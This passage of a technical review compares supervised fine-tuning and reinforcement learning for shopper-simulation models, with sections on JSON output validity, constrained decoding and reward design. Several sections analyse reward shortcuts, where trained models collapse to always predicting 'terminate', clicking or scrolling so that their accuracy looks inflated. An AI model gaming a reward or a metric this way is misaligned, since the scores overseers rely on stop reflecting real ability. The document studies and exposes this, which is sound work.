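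SFT helped some models more than others. Of the six models that Lu and colleagues trained with rationales, four scored between 15.8% and 17.3%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 11.88%, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 7.53%. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16.06%, more than the Qwen model twice its size. Size can't explain why the smaller Qwen model did better, so results may vary by several points from one training run to another. A gain of a few points from a single run should therefore be interpreted cautiously.

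The trained model also behaved more like the shoppers than prompted models did. Real shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average and used filters less than a seventh as often. Prompted models tended to keep their first query, overuse filters and buy too much. After a shopper typed "tee conector", the trained Qwen model correctly predicted a new search for "tee connector", while Claude clicked on a product in the results. Lu and colleagues suspect that prompted models buy so readily because developers optimize them to complete tasks.

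The accuracy figures look weaker next to a constant answer, which Lu and colleagues do not report. A program that always answered `terminate` would be right exactly once in each session that ends with the shopper leaving. Its accuracy for that session would be 1 divided by the number of scored steps. In the full dataset, 86% of sessions end this way, and a session has 6.2 scored steps on average. If all sessions were equally long, the constant answer would therefore average

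$$\frac{0.861}{6.25} \approx 13.8\%.$$

Differences in session length raise the average, because the constant answer scores 100% on a session with one scored step. If shoppers were equally likely to stop after every step, for example, the average would be about 30%. In the least favorable case, where every buyer's session is as short as possible and all other sessions are equally long, it would still be 12.1%.

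If the test sessions resemble the rest of the dataset, always answering `terminate` would score higher than every prompted model in the study, and possibly higher than the trained ones, despite being useless as a simulator. A score of 17.26% is therefore not good evidence by itself that a model captures how shoppers behave.

The session-outcome score is better evidence. Only 13.9% of sessions end in a purchase, so a program that always predicted a purchase at the last step would have a purchase F1 score of about 24%. DeepSeek-R1 scored less than that, at 20.01%, and the trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.86%. SFT taught the model something about who buys, though it was still often wrong.

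### Which actions account for the gain in Shop-R1

RL alone barely helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. With the binary reward, it raised the model's score from 0.32% to 1.01%, as one would expect if few groups of attempts contain a success. SFT alone reached 16.76%. Adding RL with the binary reward after SFT left the score almost unchanged at 16.55%, while adding RL with the full reward raised it to 27.72%.

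Zhang and colleagues also give accuracy for each action type. Multiplying these percentages by the number of test examples of each type gives the number of correct answers:

| Model or rule | Clicks (of 690) | Searches (of 677) | Terminations (of 512) | Total (of 1,879) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34 | 26 | 255 | 315 |
| SFT, then RL with binary reward | 56 | 22 | 233 | 311 |
| SFT, then RL with full reward | 51 | 51 | 419 | 521 |
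| Always `terminate` | 0 | 0 | 512 | 512 |

The full method gets 206 more answers right than SFT, and 164 of those are terminations. Accuracy rises from 49.80% to 81.84% on terminations, from 4.93% to 7.39% on clicks, and from 3.84% to 7.53% on searches. Always answering `terminate` would give only nine fewer correct answers than the full method.

The model still differs from the constant answer. It misses 93 terminations that the constant answer gets right, but it gets 102 clicks and searches right, compared with 60 for SFT. This 70% increase is probably more than sampling noise, since the two shares, 4.4% and 7.5% of 1,367 examples, differ by more than three standard errors if the examples are independent. Even with this improvement, the model gets more than 90% of these difficult actions wrong.

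Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is learning to identify the right button and query text, not just the right type of action. Their figures support this more for buttons than for queries. When the shopper clicked and the model also predicted a click, it named the right element 58% of the time after SFT (34 of 59) and 72% after the full method (51 of 71). When the shopper searched and the model also predicted a search, the share with the right text hardly changed, from 25% (26 of 104) to 26% (51 of 194). The number of correct searches doubled because the model predicted a search more often when the shopper searched. These shares depend on which cases each model attempts, so they are only a rough guide to its skill with buttons and queries.

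The models are weak even at choosing the type of action. The full method gets the type right in 36.40% of cases, slightly less than the 36.7% it would get by always predicting a click. SFT gets it right in only 22.25%, which is worse than choosing at random among the three types. Outputs in an invalid format may explain part of this, since they count as errors whatever the person did, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how common they were.

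The balanced test set also gives terminations too much weight. In the counts of Lu and colleagues, they make up only about 14% of the steps after the first. If the test had this more natural mix and each model kept its accuracy on each type of action, SFT would score about 11%, always answering `terminate` 14%, and the full method 18%. Terminations would account for just over 60% of the full method's gain over SFT, instead of 80%. The full method looks better on this calculation, where it clearly beats always answering `terminate`.

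Accuracy by type doesn't count false alarms, when the model closed the browser but the shopper continued. A simulator that recognizes 82% of departures could still be bad if it also ends many other sessions early. The full method predicted another action, or nothing valid, for about 90% of clicks, which suggests that this is a real risk.

The pattern is starker in the smaller models that Zhang and colleagues trained. The full method raises the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.86% to 24.11%. The model gets 253 more terminations and 2 more searches right, but 6 fewer clicks, so terminations account for the entire gain.

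With 0.5 billion parameters, the full method reaches 27.72%, the same score as the 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model gets 97.07% of terminations right, which means it correctly predicts only about two dozen of the 1,367 clicks and searches, down from 74 after SFT alone. RL made it nearly three times as accurate overall but much worse at predicting clicks and searches. Zhang and colleagues attribute the score to "over-predicting" terminations and see larger models as the remedy. The 3-billion-parameter model's predictions are more varied. Because two models with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly in what they have learned, exact match should be broken down by action type.

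### RL on OPeRA

Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of the OPeRA dataset that has typed input, clicks and scrolls but no terminations, so a model can't score well by always ending the session. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that can also process images, but gave it only text. Exact match rose from 20.23% after SFT to 38.44% after SFT and RL, which suggests that RL taught the model more than when to terminate.

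Their appendix does not report accuracy by action type, but *See, Think, Act* (Zhang, Gesi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two scores and how often each model predicted each type. After SFT, 88% of predictions were clicks and 11% were scrolls. After RL, 45% were clicks and 55% were scrolls. Neither model predicted typed input, which makes up 7% of the test set.

Scrolls seem to play the same role as terminations on ShopCART. The team merged consecutive scrolls into one action and did not distinguish up from down, so a scroll apparently has no arguments that a model could get wrong. Always predicting "scroll" would be correct on 545 of the 1,508 test steps (36.1%).

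The published figures allow an estimate of how many correct answers were scrolls. Since the models never predicted typed input, correct scrolls and correct clicks add up to the type accuracy. Most of the wrongly predicted scrolls must have been clicks in reality, so the number of wrong scrolls is roughly the number of missed clicks. Together these give

$$\text{correct scrolls} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{type accuracy} + \text{predicted scrolls} - \text{actual clicks}),$$

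with each quantity as a share of all steps. The estimates could be up to 3.5 points too high, because some typed inputs may have been among the wrong scrolls.

| Input to the model | Training | Exact match | Correct scrolls (estimate) | Other correct actions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SFT | 20.2% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Text | SFT, then RL | 38.4% | 27.8% | 10.7% |
| Text and screenshot | SFT | 24.2% | 9.7% | 14.5% |
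| Text and screenshot | SFT, then RL | 44.6% | 21.1% | 23.5% |
| Screenshot | SFT | 19.9% | 4.2% | 15.7% |
| Screenshot | SFT, then RL | 24.7% | 12.2% | 12.5% |

For the model with text alone, scrolls account for practically the whole gain. Scrolls made up 36% of the real actions, and the model went from predicting too few to predicting too many. *See, Think, Act* describes the new mix of predicted actions as more realistic. That is fair for the model with text and screenshots, where scrolls rose from 15% to 41% of predictions, but the model with text alone overshot by about as much as it had undershot.

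The result with text and screenshots is the best evidence in these experiments that RL can teach more than an easy answer. Correct actions other than scrolls, which must all be clicks on the right element, rose from about 14.5% to 23.5% of all steps. Even with the largest possible error in these estimates, the increase is more than five percentage points.

However, the SFT baseline may not have learned enough. Its learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-7}$, a hundred times lower than in the ShopCART experiment, and the model never learned to predict typed input despite ten passes over the data. More SFT might have produced part of the same gain.

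Wang and colleagues report a separate test on OPeRA, without scrolls and with few terminations. Of 902 steps, the model trained with SFT alone got 317 right (35.14%), and the model trained with SFT and RL got 357 right (39.58%). If the two samples were independent, a 95% interval for the gain would run from about 0 to 9 percentage points. Testing both models on the same steps should narrow that interval, but the steps come from perhaps 80 to 100 sessions and at most 49 users, which widens it. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

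Wang and colleagues also score a finer classification, which splits clicks into 13 kinds, such as clicks on reviews, filters or product options. RL raised the number of steps with the right kind of action by 43, from 509 to 552, and the number of exact matches by 40. Among steps with the right kind of action, the share that also had the right element and text rose only from 62% to 65%. So RL mostly improved how well the model predicted the kind of action the shopper would take next, such as looking at reviews, and had a smaller effect on how well it picked the exact element.

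The other two scores are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues give two sets of figures for what appears to be the same SFT model:

| | SFT, main results | SFT, persona and rationale comparison | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 35.14% | 35.14% | 39.58% |
| Macro-F1 for action types | 72.66% | 75.28% | 78.50% |
| Session outcome, weighted F1 | 66.29% | 75.85% | 79.45% |

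RL improves the session-outcome score by 13 points on the main figures but by less than 4 points on the others, which would be only three or four sessions. Wang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Lu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, report 35.14% and 75.85% for SFT on OPeRA. The two papers probably share a training run, so their agreement isn't an independent replication.

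RL alone did far better in this study than on ShopCART, scoring 24.72% against 1.01%. One likely reason is that the model was more accurate before training, at 7.32% compared with 0.32% for Shop-R1's model. If all steps were equally difficult, about 46% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success at the higher rate, compared with 2.5% at the lower rate. Model size explains less, since a 3-billion-parameter model trained with RL alone still reached 18.07% on OPeRA. The RL-only score also doesn't show that the model had collapsed to predicting clicks almost every time.

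### Prompted models in 2026

The best prompted model's score of 11.86% dates from early 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was new. Newer models do better, but nobody has run them on the same test. On OPeRA, Lu and colleagues measured 21.28% for GPT-4.1, 10.08% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 35.14% for their own fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 985 steps by 15 OPeRA users. They varied the description of the shopper in the prompt:

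| Description in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.14% | 19.09% |
| Persona from surveys and interviews | 8.83% | 17.06% |
| Persona inferred from behavior | 11.78% | 25.69% |

Without a persona, the newer model got about twice as many steps right as the older one. Both models received the same prompts and steps, so the comparison shows that prompted models have become better at this task without any training on shopping logs.

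The best result, 25.69%, needs more caution because the inferred persona may contain information from the sessions that the model had to predict, such as what the person was shopping for. To infer a persona, the researchers had a language model go through a user's sessions, list beliefs that could explain each action and combine them into a profile. This took about 622 model calls and $79 per user. The researchers kept 30% of each user's sessions out of this process for a different test, predicting product categories, but they mention no such separation for predicting actions.

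The researchers warn that the format of the inferred personas may also have helped, since they describe specific shopping episodes while the survey-based ones summarize traits. The survey-based personas slightly lowered accuracy for both Claude models. In the study by Wang and colleagues, including the persona in the prompt also lowered accuracy, from 10.20% to 7.32%.

A small trained model may still beat a frontier model with prompting, but comparing 25.69% with the 35.14% from SFT or the 39.58% from SFT and RL doesn't establish this. The figures come from different steps, and Chen and colleagues use a list of action types that also includes scrolling and tab switching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same in both papers, which suggests that the two tests are similarly difficult, but one shared model is weak evidence.

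Small differences in setup can change results substantially. Lu and colleagues reported a score of 3.91% for prompted Qwen2.5-3B on ShopCART, while Zhang and colleagues reported 0.32%, a twelvefold difference for the same model and source of data. The amount of history in the input also matters. When Zhang and colleagues removed the contents of earlier pages, the accuracy of the full Shop-R1 method fell from 27.72% to 14.74%. Context limits range from 32,000 tokens in their study to 65,000 in the main experiments of Wang and colleagues, so models in different papers may have had quite different amounts of information.

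*ShopMind*, whose reruns of Shop-R1 and Customer-R1 differ from the original results, also presents an agent that combines prompting with training. The agent reaches 41.22% on OPeRA and 31.29% on ShopCART. It uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model not trained on shopping sessions, to track the shopper's beliefs and intentions, propose four possible actions and simulate two steps ahead for each. A small model trained on real sessions then helps choose among them. On a third dataset, from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, accuracy fell from 53.58% to 44.72% without the trained model and to 13.27% when the agent did not track beliefs and intentions. Most of the agent's accuracy therefore seems to depend on how it uses the large model, though real shopping data makes a smaller but substantial contribution.

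These comparisons don't show whether SFT or RL would still help a frontier model, because the three teams trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A stronger model might gain less from SFT, because it already knows more about shopping, or more from RL, because it would succeed often enough to learn from its own attempts. None of the teams measured how well a person could predict another shopper's next action, so 40% could be close to the limit or far below it.

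## Producing valid structured output

A program can carry out a model's action only if it can read the model's output. The output has to parse as JSON, fit the schema (the rules about which action types and fields may appear) and contain the right values. SFT teaches models fairly easily to write output that parses and fits a simple schema. RL can teach this too, but only if the model already produces some valid output to reward. Producing the right values is much harder to learn with either method.

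### Three ways for an output to fail

In the "disney gift" step, the shopper searched again for "disney gift card". The following output contains exactly that action, but it doesn't parse:

```
{
  "rationale": "I meant "gift card", not gifts.",
  "action": {
    "type": "type_and_submit",
    "name": "search_input",
    "text": "disney gift card"
  }
}
```

JSON requires a backslash before a quotation mark inside a string. Without one, the quotation mark before "gift card" ends the rationale too early, and the whole output cannot be parsed.

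The next output parses, but it doesn't fit the schema:

```json
{
  "rationale": "I want a gift card.",
  "action": {"type": "search", "text": "disney gift card"}
}
```

A person would understand this, but Shop-R1 has no action type called `search`, and the output doesn't name the field to type in.

The last example fits the schema but has the wrong values:

```json
{
  "rationale": "This gift card looks right.",
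  "action": {"type": "click", "name": "disney_gift_card.view_product"}
}
```

If the page has no element with this name, the click is impossible. If it has one, the click works but doesn't match what the shopper did.

Complicated schemas cause many more errors. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 schemas from public sources, averaging more than 35,000 characters each. GPT-4o's output failed to parse 8% of the time and broke the schema another 13% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's output failed to parse 23% of the time. When a field had to contain special characters, such as quotation marks and backslashes, GPT-4o succeeded only 37% of the time. The shopping schema is far smaller, but its rationales and search queries can also contain quotation marks.

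The prompt template that Zhang and colleagues show the model includes comments and a trailing comma, which standard JSON forbids. If the model copied them, a strict parser would reject its output.

### How SFT and RL teach the format

Every SFT target is valid structured output. Shop-R1's training examples all use the same brackets and field names, so the model can learn the format quickly. It can't learn element names and search queries by repetition, because they change from page to page.

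SFT doesn't guarantee valid output. Its loss treats a missing backslash as an error on one token among perhaps eighty, even though the error makes the whole output invalid. Lu, Li and colleagues found that some models still made basic syntax errors after SFT.

RL scores the whole output, so the model can lose its entire reward over a missing backslash. But if no attempt in a group parses, that group gives GRPO no training signal.

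A format reward gives credit for valid output even when the action is wrong. If 5% of a model's attempts parse, about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one valid output, and training can make such outputs more common. Shop-R1 gives a reward of 0.5 for valid JSON and 0.3 for the right action type. Other projects punish invalid output. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, ends an attempt as soon as a tool call breaks the schema and gives the attempt a negative reward.

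Zhang and colleagues prove that GRPO learns the same thing whether failures earn 0 or −1. The proof assumes that changing the penalty only shifts and rescales the rewards, which is true with two reward levels, but Shop-R1 has more. Suppose the shopper left the site, and four attempts earn 0 (unreadable), 0.5 and 0.5 (valid, but the wrong action) and 0.8 (a correct termination). The two valid but wrong outputs get an advantage of +0.17. If the unreadable output earned −1 instead, their advantage would rise to +0.43, and that of the correct output would fall from +1.22 to +0.85. A penalty can therefore make valid formatting count for more relative to choosing the right action.

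### Shop-R1 without the format reward or without SFT

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the format reward and SFT contribute by removing each from the full method. These are the results for their 3-billion-parameter model, along with the simpler training runs:

| Training | Exact match | Right action type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32% | 15.33% |
| RL alone, binary reward | 1.01% | 6.17% |
| RL alone, full reward | 4.63% | 36.56% |
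| SFT alone | 16.76% | 22.25% |
| SFT, then RL with binary reward | 16.55% | 23.74% |
| SFT, then RL without the format reward | 2.87% | 3.19% |
| SFT, then RL with full reward | 27.72% | 36.40% |

Without the format reward, RL made the SFT model much worse. The number of steps with the right action type fell from 418 to 60 out of 1,879. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model has no signal to learn from because unparseable outputs earn no credit. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model with no signal would have stayed near its starting accuracy of 16.76%, so something must have pushed it away from valid output. The lack of a format reward isn't enough to explain the drop either, since RL with only the binary exact-match reward left accuracy almost unchanged.

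One possible cause is the reward for confident rationales, which the run with the binary reward did not include. A model could earn this reward without writing an action that parses. Its weight is only 0.005, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so if all attempts in a group earn equal rewards for their actions, tiny differences in confidence become full-sized advantages. The model would learn to write confident text whether or not its output parses. A format reward would counteract this by favoring attempts that parse. This is only a guess, and testing it would require a run with neither the confidence reward nor the format reward.

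The run without SFT had an action-type accuracy of 36.56%, as good as the full method's, but an exact match of only 4.63%. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their view that the model needs SFT to learn button names and queries.

The counts support this, with some caveats. The model got the action type right on 687 steps but matched the whole action on only 87. A correct termination is always an exact match, so the other 600 were clicks or searches with the wrong element or text. The model therefore got the element or text right in at most 13% of the cases where it correctly predicted a click or search, and the share is lower if any of the 87 exact matches were terminations. After SFT alone, the share was 37% (60 of 163).

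However, the model without SFT correctly predicted a click or search far more often, so it may have produced more correct strings in total (up to 87, compared with 60 after SFT alone). Most of SFT's lead in exact match comes from its 255 correct terminations. RL taught the model to produce readable actions more often, but it may not have taught it much about choosing between them. Always clicking would do as well on action type, with a macro-F1 of 17.9%. The model's F1 was 21.92%, which suggests that it mostly predicted a single type.

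Even the untrained model struggled with more than format. When the shopper clicked, the model predicted a click 39% of the time, so at least that share of its outputs was readable. But it named the right element on only 4 of those 690 steps.

### RL without SFT on the task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, report a case in which the output format kept RL from working. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to play a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. The model had to answer in JSON, with fields for the cards, their numbers and the formula. Every run that began with RL failed to improve. The untrained model wrote long, rambling responses instead of JSON, so the researchers could not extract an answer to score, and RL had no useful reward to learn from. In one example, the model started writing a Python program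 to search for a solution and ran out of space.

They conclude that SFT is necessary when the starting model doesn't follow instructions, not that RL always needs it. They also note that their result doesn't contradict DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned through RL alone to put its reasoning and answer between separate tags, but that format is much simpler than a JSON action with several fields.

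Some agents had similar trouble. In *WebAgent-R1* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed 6.1% of web tasks before training, and RL without SFT made it slightly worse. The researchers suspect it rarely earned a reward because its actions were often incomplete, for example missing a required argument. *AdaTooler-V* (2025), which trains models to use tools on images and videos, also reports worse results without SFT and gives a similar explanation. Both models may have lacked knowledge of the task as well as the format.

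The amount of SFT can matter too. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) compares RL runs started from checkpoints saved at different points in SFT. After 21% of the SFT steps, the reward stayed at zero in all three versions of the experiment. After 43%, it began to rise in two of them. This doesn't show whether the extra SFT improved the format or the moves.

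Experiments with tool calls show that RL can succeed without additional SFT. A tool call resembles a shopping action: the model names a function and supplies its arguments in JSON. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained four small models on 4,000 examples. They gave one point for output with the required parts in the right order, plus a score from −3 to 3 for the correctness of the call. These are the overall scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use:

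| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO alone | SFT on 400 examples, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 40.7% | 46.2% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.5% | 58.4% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 44.2% | 44.1% | 42.5% |

GRPO alone was clearly best for the Qwen models and tied with SFT for the Llama model. But SFT made the largest Qwen model perform worse than it did untrained, so the SFT baseline may have been weak.

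Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN obtained nearly the opposite result in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026). They trained six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three datasets. On new examples from the same dataset, SFT was best in 15 of 18 comparisons, GRPO in two, and SFT followed by GRPO in one. The combined method used half the data for each stage.

The choice of SFT method may explain part of the disagreement. Laskar and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they also tried ordinary SFT, which updates every weight:

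| Test set | Ordinary SFT | GRPO | SFT with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 80.4% | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| ToolACE | 22.8% | 25.5% | 30.4% |
| Glaive | 44.1% | 46.1% | 47.6% |

GRPO does better than ordinary SFT and worse than LoRA on all three test sets. The choice of test also matters, because Qian and colleagues used a separate benchmark, while these test examples come from the same datasets as the training data.

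Both studies show that a model can improve at tool calls without task-specific SFT. GRPO alone raised accuracy over the untrained model in 17 of Laskar and colleagues' 18 comparisons. But these models had a much better start than Shop-R1's. They had already learned to follow instructions, and even the smallest one got 66% of xLAM calls exactly right before training.

RL is especially useful when valid examples are hard to obtain. Lu, Li and colleagues could not produce enough valid JSON for their most complicated schemas, so they had few good targets for SFT. RL needs only a program that can check an output. On their benchmark, RL raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.5% to 79.7%, compared with 60.6% for SFT on the data they had.

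Part of their method was to give partial credit. If an output doesn't parse, their checker finds the error, works around it and scores the rest. In a short experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, RL with a pass-or-fail reward raised accuracy from 28.5% to 31.2%, and RL with partial credit raised it to 35.6%. Having the model write a comment about each field before filling it in helped more, raising accuracy to 44.9% with the pass-or-fail reward, so a short rationale can help a model get the format right.

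Newer web agents also depend less on SFT, though it still helps. *OpenWebRL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved through RL with or without an initial SFT stage, but the version with SFT kept a lead of about 10% in success rate throughout training. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent that still learns basic operations through SFT before two stages of RL.

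### Constrained decoding

Developers can also enforce a format without training. In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens the grammar allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 100%. Suppose a model is about to write the action type and gives 50% to `search`, 30% to `click` and 20% to `type_and_submit`. The program removes `search`, which the schema doesn't allow, and the other two rise to 60% and 40%. As long as the model finishes its output, the result will parse and fit the schema.

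Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this can't lower the probability of the right answer if the grammar allows that answer and the prompt, expected format and rationale stay the same. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at position $t$ of the right answer. Constrained decoding changes the probability of that answer to

$$p_C(a^* \mid q, r) = \frac{p(a^* \mid q, r)}{\prod_t Z_t}.$$

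Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so the probability of a valid output stays the same or rises. If the model puts 20% of its probability on a forbidden token at one position and none on forbidden tokens elsewhere, the probability of a correct answer rises from 10% to 12.5%. In a test on joining the last letters of names, constraints raised the accuracy of six Qwen models by 3 to 6 percentage points when the prompt and reasoning were the same.

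Other measurements show large losses. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking for JSON had little effect on three models, but enforcing a JSON grammar lowered their scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraints raised a weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75%, but lowered the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a much larger model, from 92.5% to 35.0%.

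*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives the clearest example of valid output with wrong values. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output fitted the schema whether the prompt asked for JSON or the decoder enforced the schema, but the share of correct outputs was 91.5% with the prompt and only 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's duration. In one case, the model scheduled a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes, an error that a calendar would have accepted.

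If Nguyen and colleagues are right, removing invalid tokens can't have caused this drop, because the model already wrote valid output every time and there was almost nothing to remove. Either the decoder must have also ruled out some valid JSON, perhaps by enforcing a certain field order or spacing, or something else must have differed between the two conditions. The size of any drop from constrained decoding therefore depends on the details of the software, and developers have to measure it for each model.

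The proof also takes the rationale as given. If the constraints apply to the rationale too, they can change the model's reasoning, which could improve or worsen the results. Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning inside a JSON field with free reasoning followed by a separate formatting step. Free reasoning did better for four of six models. Qwen3.5-9B scored 89.9% with free reasoning and 77% with JSON, though the JSON score varied widely between runs and prompts. Qwen3-8B did better with JSON, scoring 78.4% compared with 72.4%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a larger model did the separate formatting. Ray recommends letting small models reason freely and applying constraints only at the end.

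A shopping model could follow this advice fairly easily, since it writes the rationale before the action. The grammar could also list the clickable elements on the current page, which would guarantee that the chosen element exists but would not help much with choosing the right one. On a page with 1,000 elements, a random valid click would match the shopper's 0.1% of the time, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts would contain a match for RL to reward.

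## Reward design and the shortcuts models find

Once a model writes valid output, it can raise its reward by favoring actions that are easy to get right. To prevent this, Shop-R1 and Customer-R1 gave hard actions up to about 2,000 times as much reward as easy ones, but some of their models still favored easy actions. This may be because GRPO's formula divides rewards by their spread within each group, which cancels the large weights in many of the cases where they were supposed to help.

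### The two reward schemes

Shop-R1 gives a reward of 0.5 for valid JSON and another 0.3 for the right action type. Clicks and searches of the right type also get 0.2 for filling in the required fields, and naming the right search field adds at most 0.1. By far the largest part of the reward is 1,000 times the similarity between the model's text and the shopper's, where the text is the element name in a click or the query in a search. Zhang and colleagues measure similarity with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and give credit only above a threshold, such as 0.75.

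Customer-R1 gives an output a format reward, presumably 1, plus a second reward only if the whole action matches, with no credit for similar text. The second reward is 2,000 for typed text, 1,000 for most clicks, 10 for choosing a product option such as a size, and 1 for terminating or for clicking on reviews or the search button. When RL follows SFT, a wrong click has a penalty of 1.

Suppose the shopper searches for "disney gift card". Leaving out Shop-R1's small reward for confident rationales, possible outputs would score as follows:

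| Model's output | Shop-R1 | Customer-R1, after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "disney gift card" | 1,001.1 | 2,001 |
| Search for "disney store gift card" | 858.2 | 1 |
| Search for "disney gift ideas" | 1.1 | 1 |
| Click on a gift card | 0.5 | 0 |
| Terminate | 0.5 | 1 |
| Invalid JSON | 0 | 0 |

In Shop-R1, "Disney store gift card" has a similarity of 0.86 and earns most of the reward. "Disney gift ideas" has a similarity of 0.67, which is below the threshold, so it earns almost nothing. In Customer-R1, the penalty for a wrong click cancels the format reward, so a wrong click earns no more than unreadable output. Terminating is just as wrong, but the model keeps the format reward.

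### Models that collapsed to one action

With RL alone, Customer-R1 learned to click almost every time. Wang and colleagues report these counts for the 902 test steps:

| Action type | Shoppers' actions | Model's predictions | Right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 786 | 831 | 739 |
| Text input | 76 | 4 | 1 |
| Terminate | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 67 | 0 |

The model chose the right action type 740 times, fewer than the 786 it would have got right by always clicking. It typed text only four times, although typing the correct text would have earned the largest reward.

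This happened in all five versions of RL alone that Wang and colleagues report, which differ in model size, context length and whether they include personas or rationales. Their macro-F1 for action types was between 31.1% and 31.3%, compared with 31.0% for always clicking.

Shop-R1 had already been through SFT, but it learned a different shortcut when Zhang and colleagues removed parts of its reward. In one test, they removed the scaling factor of 1,000. In another, they kept that factor but replaced partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward for the action. Both tests kept the format reward.

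| Version | Exact match | Right action type | Action-type F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 27.72% | 36.40% | 31.28% |
| No scaling | 27.83% | 27.20% | 11.70% |
| No partial credit | 27.04% | 27.46% | 12.11% |
| Always `terminate` (calculated) | 27.2% | 27.2% | 11.7% |

Both reduced versions look almost exactly like a program that always closes the browser. Zhang and colleagues confirm that these models came to favor `terminate` and rarely tried anything else. The problem doesn't show up in exact match, where the version without scaling scores slightly higher than the full method.

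The calculated F1 weights each action type by how common it is. A plain average would be 14.3%, so Zhang and colleagues probably used the weighted version. The row without scaling also contains an error, because its exact match is higher than its type accuracy, which is impossible when an exact match requires the right type.

The full reward doesn't always prevent this behavior either, since the 0.5-billion-parameter model still terminated often. When Zhang and colleagues reused the scheme on OPeRA in *See, Think, Act*, scrolling became the easy action. The text-only model's exact match rose, but its type accuracy fell from 60.86% to 57.27%.

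### Why SFT helps with rare actions

RL can reward only actions that the model tries, so a large reward for a rare action has no effect if the model never takes it. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why RL works better after SFT. The SFT model already gives rare actions some probability, so RL can refine a balanced policy instead of discovering those actions.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how much GRPO learns from a prompt that the model gets right with probability $p$. With rewards of 0 or 1, a group of $G$ attempts gives no signal if every attempt gets the same reward, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight at a success rate of 5%, that probability is about two-thirds, and the average update across all groups, including those with no signal, is 54% of what very large groups would give.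 Reaching 95% of the large-group update would take 69 attempts per group, compared with 11 for a prompt that the model gets right half the time.

SFT helps some actions much more than others. Shop-R1's SFT model was right at least ten times as often on terminations as on clicks or searches. If all steps of the same type were equally difficult, a group of eight samples would contain both a match and a failure for 99% of terminations, 33% of clicks and 27% of searches. Without partial credit, the model can learn which action to choose only from these mixed groups, so it would learn from terminations three to four times as often as from clicks or searches. This could explain why the version without partial credit collapsed.

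### Why a reward of 1,000 may teach no more than a reward of 1

Both teams use large weights to make up for the difficulty of an action. Zhang and colleagues argue that always terminating "no longer yields a competitive payoff" when a correct click or search can earn 1,000 points. That would be true if training maximized the average reward, but GRPO rescales the rewards first. The following argument is derived from the published formulas, and neither team reports it as a result.

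Each prompt comes from one step of a real session and has one recorded action. Within its group, GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose $k$ of $G$ outputs succeed and all successes earn the same reward, as do all failures. The advantages are then

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

The size of the reward does not affect GRPO's advantages. With one success in four, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether the rewards are {1000, 0, 0, 0} or {1, 0, 0, 0}. In Shop-R1, GRPO therefore assigns the same advantages to a group with one correct search and three wrong clicks (rewards {1001.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5}) as to a group with one correct termination and three wrong clicks (rewards {0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5}).

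*ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, states the general rule that multiplying all rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The multiplier can differ from group to group. Zhang and colleagues' proof about zero and negative rewards relies on the same invariance, but they don't mention that it also affects their factor of 1,000.

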